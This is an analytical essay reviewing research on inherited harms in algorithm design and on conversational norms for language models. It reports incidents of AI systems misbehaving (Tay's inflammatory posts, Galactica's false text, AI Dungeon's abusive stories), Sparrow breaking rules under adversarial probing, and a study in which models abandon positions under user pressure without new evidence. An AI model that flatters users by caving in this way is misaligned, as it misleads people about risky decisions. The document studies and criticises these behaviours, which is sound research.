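Lower levels also influence higher ones, because limits on money, computing power and data affect which problem a designer chooses to solve. Insurance claims record costs cheaply and precisely, while health has no single measure, which probably helps explain why the industry predicts costs. Kasirzadeh and Klein give the example of a team that can afford only free datasets, all of which are biased. Paying for better data wouldn't change an unjust goal, but it would let the team choose a better mathematical problem.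 They think some limits can't be overcome, such as when the most ethical algorithm would take impossibly long to run. Even then, a programmer can often find a faster method that gives nearly the same answers.

### Which harms pass down?

The realization argument works for the payday lender because its goal is to profit from trapped borrowers, so any software that achieves the goal must harm them. Most goals leave more unspecified. For example, "Release prisoners when the risk is low" doesn't settle who should bear the harm from mistakes, and two systems that faithfully implement this goal can distribute that harm very differently.

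Alphabetical order, which Kasirzadeh and Klein use as a neutral example, once caused harm of this kind. Catherine Stinson describes in *Fuck the Algorithm* how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes alphabetically in 2020, before they had hired enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The shortage meant that some children would have waited under any method, but a lottery would have achieved the same goal without concentrating the delay on one ethnic group. Choices at a lower level can therefore avoid harms that a goal only makes likely, but not those it guarantees.

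Kasirzadeh and Klein overlook this difference when they write in their conclusion that higher-level problems will "necessarily" be inherited, and that some systems can't be made ethical "even in principle". That is true of the payday lender, but as a general claim it is stronger than their thesis, which allows exceptions, and half of their argument is about what institutions tend to do. They are more careful on their conference poster, where they write that lower-level changes can't overcome such problems "in any robust way".

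The institutional argument has a gap too. Managers correct the failures that they or their tests find, and they have little reason to reverse a change that reduces harm without hindering the goal. People outside the institution can also oppose the original specification. In 2020 the UK replaced cancelled school exams with grades from a statistical model, which gave no pupil a top grade if their school had never had one. Stinson reports mass protests, and the authorities reversed the decisions. Kasirzadeh and Klein can count this as a change at the functional level, since it was political, but it still shows that institutions don't always protect a system's original goal.

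### When a supplier refuses

Now suppose the payday lender doesn't build its own predictor but rents a general-purpose AI model from another company. The supplier's published policy forbids using the model to exploit people in financial difficulty, and the model won't rank applicants by how long they will stay in debt. To the lender, the model is a component that fails to carry out the lender's goal. The lender can't fix this by reviewing code, because it doesn't control the model and the supplier doesn't want to change it.

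This could be a lasting fix at a lower level, which would count against the thesis. Or the refusal could faithfully implement a higher-level goal that belongs to the supplier. The second description is more accurate, and it fits the decision to include regulations and social practices in the functional level. But if every lasting fix counts as a change of goal, then no lasting fix could ever be a counterexample, and the thesis becomes much less informative.

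The thesis is more useful as a claim about control. The lender's own programmer can't keep a safeguard in place if her employer wants it removed, but a supplier can, as long as it chooses to and the lender has no other supplier to turn to. If another supplier will rent out a model that does the ranking, the lender will switch and the harm will return, much as Kasirzadeh and Klein would predict. If all suppliers refuse, or the law requires them to, the protection could last for years even if the lender's aims don't change.

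### Other accounts of where bias is located

Stinson separates the question of where bias enters a system from the question of who is responsible for it. Kasirzadeh and Klein also hold that a level of analysis doesn't identify the person to blame. But Stinson locates bias at stages of work (choosing a problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and using it) and doesn't claim that later stages inherit the faults of earlier ones.

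Stinson's example of k-means clustering shows how the two accounts can overlap. The method divides data points into a chosen number of groups by placing centres to minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. If the data contain one large, spread-out population and one small, distant one, k-means with two centres may place both in the large population and treat the small one as outliers. A small change to the quantity it minimises gives each population its own centre. Stinson counts this as bias in the algorithm itself. For Kasirzadeh and Klein it would be a computational problem that can be repaired at the same level. Stinson's stages are probably more convenient for a team deciding whose work to check, but Kasirzadeh and Klein's levels are more useful for deciding whether a repair can succeed at all.

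*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) raises a difficulty for both by arguing that ethical significance usually comes from the relation between a fact about the implementation and a fact about its context, not from either alone. The Toronto delay is a good example, because it required the combination of an alphabetical list, a shortage of teachers and an uneven distribution of surnames. There may be no good answer to which of these contained the problem, but it still makes sense to ask which was easiest to change.

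The boundaries between levels are also sometimes fuzzy, as Kasirzadeh and Klein admit. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which also applies Marr's framework to moral questions, finds that moral theories blur the line between a problem and the method for solving it. This matters because, under the thesis, a fix for an ethical problem can work at the level where the problem arose but should fail one level down.

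The thesis has had little uptake so far. ANU's record of Kasirzadeh and Klein's paper showed six citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2026. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) lists the paper in its references, along with Kasirzadeh and Smart's paper on counterfactuals. Stinson's paper, dated eight months after the conference, doesn't cite Kasirzadeh and Klein.

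## Norms of conversation for language models

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask what it would take for conversational agents designed to help people to communicate well. Removing harms one at a time doesn't determine what good communication is, so they propose that developers also work out its norms and design agents to follow them.

They look for these norms in pragmatics, the study of how context and purpose contribute to what an utterance means. In one example, a user upset about politics in the Middle East asks what to do, and the agent suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Taken literally, that includes bullying a colleague, if that would help. Most people would take it to mean something like talking to a friend, because they rely on assumptions that speakers share and rarely state.

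### Five kinds of utterance

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify utterances by what a speaker does with them, following the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. Each kind has its own test of success, so a single measure of truthfulness can't cover them all.

| Kind | What the speaker does | Test | Advice for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Describes the world | Is it true? | No general objection |
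| Directive | Tries to get the listener to act | Does the action serve a goal the listener has reason to pursue? | No general objection |
| Expressive | Expresses a state of mind | Does the speaker have that state of mind? | Be wary, with exceptions |
| Performative | Changes something by saying so | Does the change happen? | Avoid in most contexts |
| Commissive | Commits to a future action | Does the speaker keep the commitment? | Avoid if the agent has no lasting identity or no means to act |

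Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "It is raining. Take an umbrella." The first sentence is an assertive, and it is true if it is raining where the user is. The second is a directive, which can't be true or false. It is good advice if an umbrella would keep the user dry and she has reason to want that, and bad advice in a gale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a directive succeeds when it persuades the listener, whether or not the advice is good. A developer who measured only how often users followed an agent's advice would therefore also reward persuasive bad advice.

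"I'm sorry you got wet" is an expressive. It seems to imply that the chatbot can feel sorry, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether AI systems could have minds. They advise caution with such statements but would, for example, allow a therapy agent to say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the nature of the interaction is clear. The last sentence is a commissive, and it will fail if the software keeps no record of the conversation. The reply contains no performative, such as "I hereby cancel your picnic booking", which would work only if the chatbot had the authority to cancel bookings.

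The test for promises is awkward because a developer has to decide beforehand whether the agent may say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow", and nobody can apply the test until the next day. Asking whether the agent has the means to keep the promise would be more useful, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in effect do this in their practical advice.

### Grice's four maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice thought of conversation as cooperation, in which each contribution should suit the purpose that the speakers have accepted. He spelled this out in four maxims:

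- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and not much more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, and avoid ambiguity and needless length.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think agents should follow these maxims, but point out that the maxims don't determine what to say, because what each one requires depends on the purpose of the conversation. A good answer to "why is the sky blue?" is different for a physicist and a six-year-old. They suggest that quantity may work much the same way across domains, while quality varies more. Their own examples cast doubt on this. They contrast journal articles, which need precise language and citations, with school textbooks, which may simplify. The right amount of information differs between these at least as much as the standard of truth does.

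Grice also used the maxims to explain how people understand what a speaker leaves out. In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) imagine a parent asking whether a child has finished dinner. The child replies, "I have eaten my carrots." The parent infers that some food is left, since a cooperative child who had finished would have said so. An agent that only obeyed the maxims, without using them to interpret other people, would miss this inference.

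### Science, democratic debate and storytelling

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add discursive ideals to say more about what an agent should do. These ideals are norms of good speech, each specific to one domain of conversation. The two describe three domains and give an example of a system that went wrong in each.

Galactica was a language model that Meta trained on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks and other texts to help researchers and students. Meta withdrew the public demonstration three days after launching it in November 2022, because the model produced false, racist or sexist text in response to some prompts. Scientists talk to each other to explain, predict or control things, so the norms of scientific conversation include accuracy, consistency and simplicity. These norms can conflict; for instance, a complicated curve may fit a set of data better than a straight line, which is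 easier to understand.

Scientific claims also involve values. A regulator that demands very strong evidence before calling a chemical toxic will rarely condemn a safe one, which suits producers, but will more often clear a dangerous one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore want a scientific agent to be able to state the value judgements behind a claim.

In a post on DeepMind's website, *In conversation with AI*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) give an example of their standard. An agent should report that Proxima Centauri, at 4.246 light years, is the closest star to Earth only after the underlying model has checked this against the facts. The sentence is literally false, because the Sun is closer, but readers supply "apart from the Sun" without noticing. The example therefore also shows how hard it would be to automate the check.

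Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example for democratic debate is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting obscene and inflammatory messages. Political conversation has to let people who disagree live and work together, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider civility its main virtue. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun describes civility as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. Customs of civility can be unjust, as when a caste society demands displays of deference, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want agents to follow the values behind civility rather than local rules of politeness. At a minimum, this rules out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to wreck a discussion. Some theories of democracy ask for more, such as using only arguments that rest on assumptions everyone shares. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that agents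 have no right to free speech because agents aren't citizens.

Someone still has to decide what respect requires. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, distinguish two ways of collecting human judgements to train a model. Developers can give raters a detailed definition, or they can record how raters differ when using their own ideas. With civility, the first method builds in one group's view of respect, while the second records many views but leaves open which one the agent should follow.

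The third domain is storytelling. In the startup Latitude's game *AI Dungeon*, a language model continues an adventure story from whatever the player types. A monitoring system found that some players' prompts led the model to write sexual stories about children. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think creative conversation aims at originality and free expression, so the norms of accuracy and civility are much weaker there. For example, an agent playing a pirate may swear revenge and promise treasure even though it has no feelings to express or treasure to give.

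Some of these incidents support the theory better than others. Civility explains what was wrong with Tay, and accuracy explains what was wrong with Galactica's false science. But originality doesn't explain what was wrong with the stories in *AI Dungeon*, and could even be used to excuse them. The objection to those stories is that they are abusive, the kind of problem developers were already trying to remove. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep harm reduction as part of their approach, and they need it to account for this case.

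### Advice for designers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw seven conclusions for people who build agents. Developers should make Grice's maxims specific enough to use and evaluate different kinds of utterance differently. They need more research on the gap between literal and contextual meaning, and a wider range of people to label training data. The discursive ideals need work from several disciplines and from the public, who should have a say in how to weigh them against each other. Developers may have to restrict expressives, performatives and commissives where these would give users a false idea of what an agent is. Finally, the framework could help people and software evaluate real conversations.

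The remaining conclusion, which is the most original, concerns what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "context construction and elucidation", in which an agent helps a person see what a conversation is for. Someone on a debate site might ask an agent to show that people who disagree with them about tax are idiots. The agent could reply with the best arguments on each side, and the user might learn something about debate as well as about tax. This could be valuable, but it would also give a company that runs a popular agent some power to teach millions of people its own idea of a good debate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's call for public participation is a sensible response, though they don't explain how it would work.

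Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their account is limited to written English and relies on one philosophical tradition, the theory of speech acts. They describe their survey of each domain as impressionistic. They also recognise that real conversations mix domains. Political satire, for example, is both creative and political, and it may break the rules of civility on purpose. This mixing is a serious difficulty for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same person may ask it a medical question, request a poem and start a political argument within ten minutes.

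### Keeping track of the context

Sterken and Kirkpatrick say they are building on the paper's "more normative work". They ask whether language models can follow a conversation well enough to meet norms like these. An agent can't apply the norms of storytelling, for instance, unless it recognises that the user is telling a story. They list eleven things an agent should be able to do, such as keeping track of what both sides take for granted, repairing misunderstandings and letting users check how it has understood the context.

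Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that memory presents a dilemma. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. If the beginning of a long conversation drops out, the model may no longer have the name that "he" refers to, or may recommend a repair that conflicts with its earlier advice. If developers keep more of the text, the model may mix up separate topics, for example by answering a question about a bill with steps for fixing a software bug. They compare this mixing to social media, where friends, relatives and employers all read the same post.

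They are inclined to think that such limits are insurmountable in principle, but their paper doesn't establish this and is more convincing as a list of things to test. A system that remembers too much or too little can still be improved, and they suggest improvements themselves, such as having an agent ask which instruction matters more when a user wants an email to be both formal and casual. They also claim that models treat the first prompt as a fixed frame for everything that follows. But by their own account, a model receives the earlier turns along with each new one, so a user who changes the subject also changes the model's input.

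### Norms in training and testing

DeepMind was already training an agent on explicit rules when Kasirzadeh and Gabriel released their paper. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which Gabriel co-wrote, describes Sparrow, an agent for answering factual questions. The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow. They asked people to choose the best of several replies and, in separate conversations, to try to make the agent break a particular rule. They trained one set of models to predict which replies people would prefer and another model to predict when a reply would break a rule, then used both to train Sparrow. It broke the rule in 8 per cent of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78 per cent of the time.

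One rule barred Sparrow from claiming "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would allow exceptions for therapy and stories, but a simple ban makes sense for an agent with one job. Glaese and colleagues chose factual questions partly because success is easier to define for them, which fits the view that standards depend on a conversation's purpose.

Other researchers have used Grice's maxims directly. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, applied them to what people say to an agent. A GPT-4 agent, with or without the maxims in its prompt, had to help a person collect a gem in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. Of the 55 instructions, 35 were incomplete, impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" when there were three keys and two red doors in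 the way. The agent handed over two keys with the maxims and one without them. Overall, it got 95 per cent of the actions right with the maxims and 75 per cent without them.

The difference is large, but the maxims may not explain all of it. The first version also had to write down what was wrong with each instruction before replying, and any useful checklist might have helped as well. The first author did the scoring.

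*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the maxims help a model judge replies. GPT-4o chose the better of two replies at the end of a long conversation, and scored a point only if it picked the one marked as preferred in both orders. On one test set from Anthropic, it scored 55.7 per cent with ordinary instructions, 49.8 per cent when it compared the replies maxim by maxim, and 59.8 per cent when it classified each turn by function, such as asking, thanking or offering. Using the maxims to settle the cases where classifying by function gave no consistent answer raised the score to 62.6 per cent.

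On this test set, Ramnath and colleagues report that using the maxims settled another 6.8 per cent of the cases, 2.8 per cent correctly and 4.0 per cent incorrectly. This suggests that the maxims did not help here, though the researchers take the last result to show that the maxims add something. On the other three sets of conversations, using the maxims gave more right answers than wrong ones. One would expect roughly this mixed record if, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say, the maxims need a good deal of context before they favour one reply over another.

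### Disagreement under pressure

A cooperative agent may be too ready to agree. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, start from Grice, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, but don't cite their paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that an agent should mark the limits of a view, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for good reasons. They call the last of these repair.

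To test this, they wrote 198 short conversations about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. After the model's first reply, the user insists, without offering any new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of a subset of 100. The coders judged that Claude had simply given in for 49 per cent of its changes of position and had good reasons for only 18 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62 and 11 per cent.

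Vishwarupe and colleagues also give each reply under pressure a score, S × G × R. S is 1 if the reply marks the limits of a view, and G is 1 if it names the disagreement; otherwise each is 0. R ranges from 0 for giving in to 1 for holding firm with reasons or changing position on good grounds. They report an average of 0.21 for Claude, but by their own definition it can't exceed 0.116, because only 11.6 per cent of Claude's second replies had an S of 1 and the rest score zero.

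The simpler figures are more useful, although they need some care. The coders counted unclear cases as giving in, and because the user never offers a new argument, a model could change its position for a good reason only by finding one itself. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it may have been reasonable. Even so, the results point to a gap in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of civility. An agent could be respectful and tolerant throughout a political discussion and still tell each person they were right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count honesty about one's opinions among the democratic virtues, but this doesn't fill the gap, because it is unclear what an agent's honest opinion would be. A norm about when to change position is easier to test.

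### Agents that can act

Some of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice depended on what agents could do in 2022. Agents in 2026 can keep information between conversations, send email and buy things. One with a calendar can keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow", so the main reason for avoiding such promises no longer applies to it. It is still unclear who is responsible if the reminder never comes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deny that existing agents are morally responsible for what they say, which suggests that the company is accountable for the promise.

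The situation has changed more for performatives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that agents usually lack the authority that performatives need to take effect, so an agent that said "I accept the seller's offer" would normally have changed nothing. But if a user has given an agent permission to shop, the same words may commit her to paying. The danger now is that a performative will take effect when the user didn't want it to, and a sensible rule would be for the agent to check with her before any purchase outside the limits she has set.

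Agents also need a new rule for reporting their actions. Sparrow's rules treated any claim by an agent to have taken a real-world action as false. That was reasonable for a system that could only search the web and write replies, but a statement like "I've sent the email" may now be true. An agent should say this only after it has sent the email.

Companies have also begun to publish general standards for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), emphasised the freedom "to explore, debate, and create", along with guardrails against real harm. These three verbs roughly match Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three domains, but this is not evidence that OpenAI drew on their work.

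Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that no one standard fits every conversation. A single specification for a general-purpose model is compatible with this view if it lets the standards vary. On their account, a rule about honesty should apply to factual claims but not to a villain's lies in a story. A rule about feelings should let a character be heartbroken but make clear to a lonely user what kind of system is replying. The hardest cases are those in which a story leads to a real action. Suppose a user asks an agent playing a butler to promise to email her sister, and the agent has access to her email. "Certainly, madam" could be a line in the story or a commitment to send a message, so the agent should find out which she means before it sends anything.
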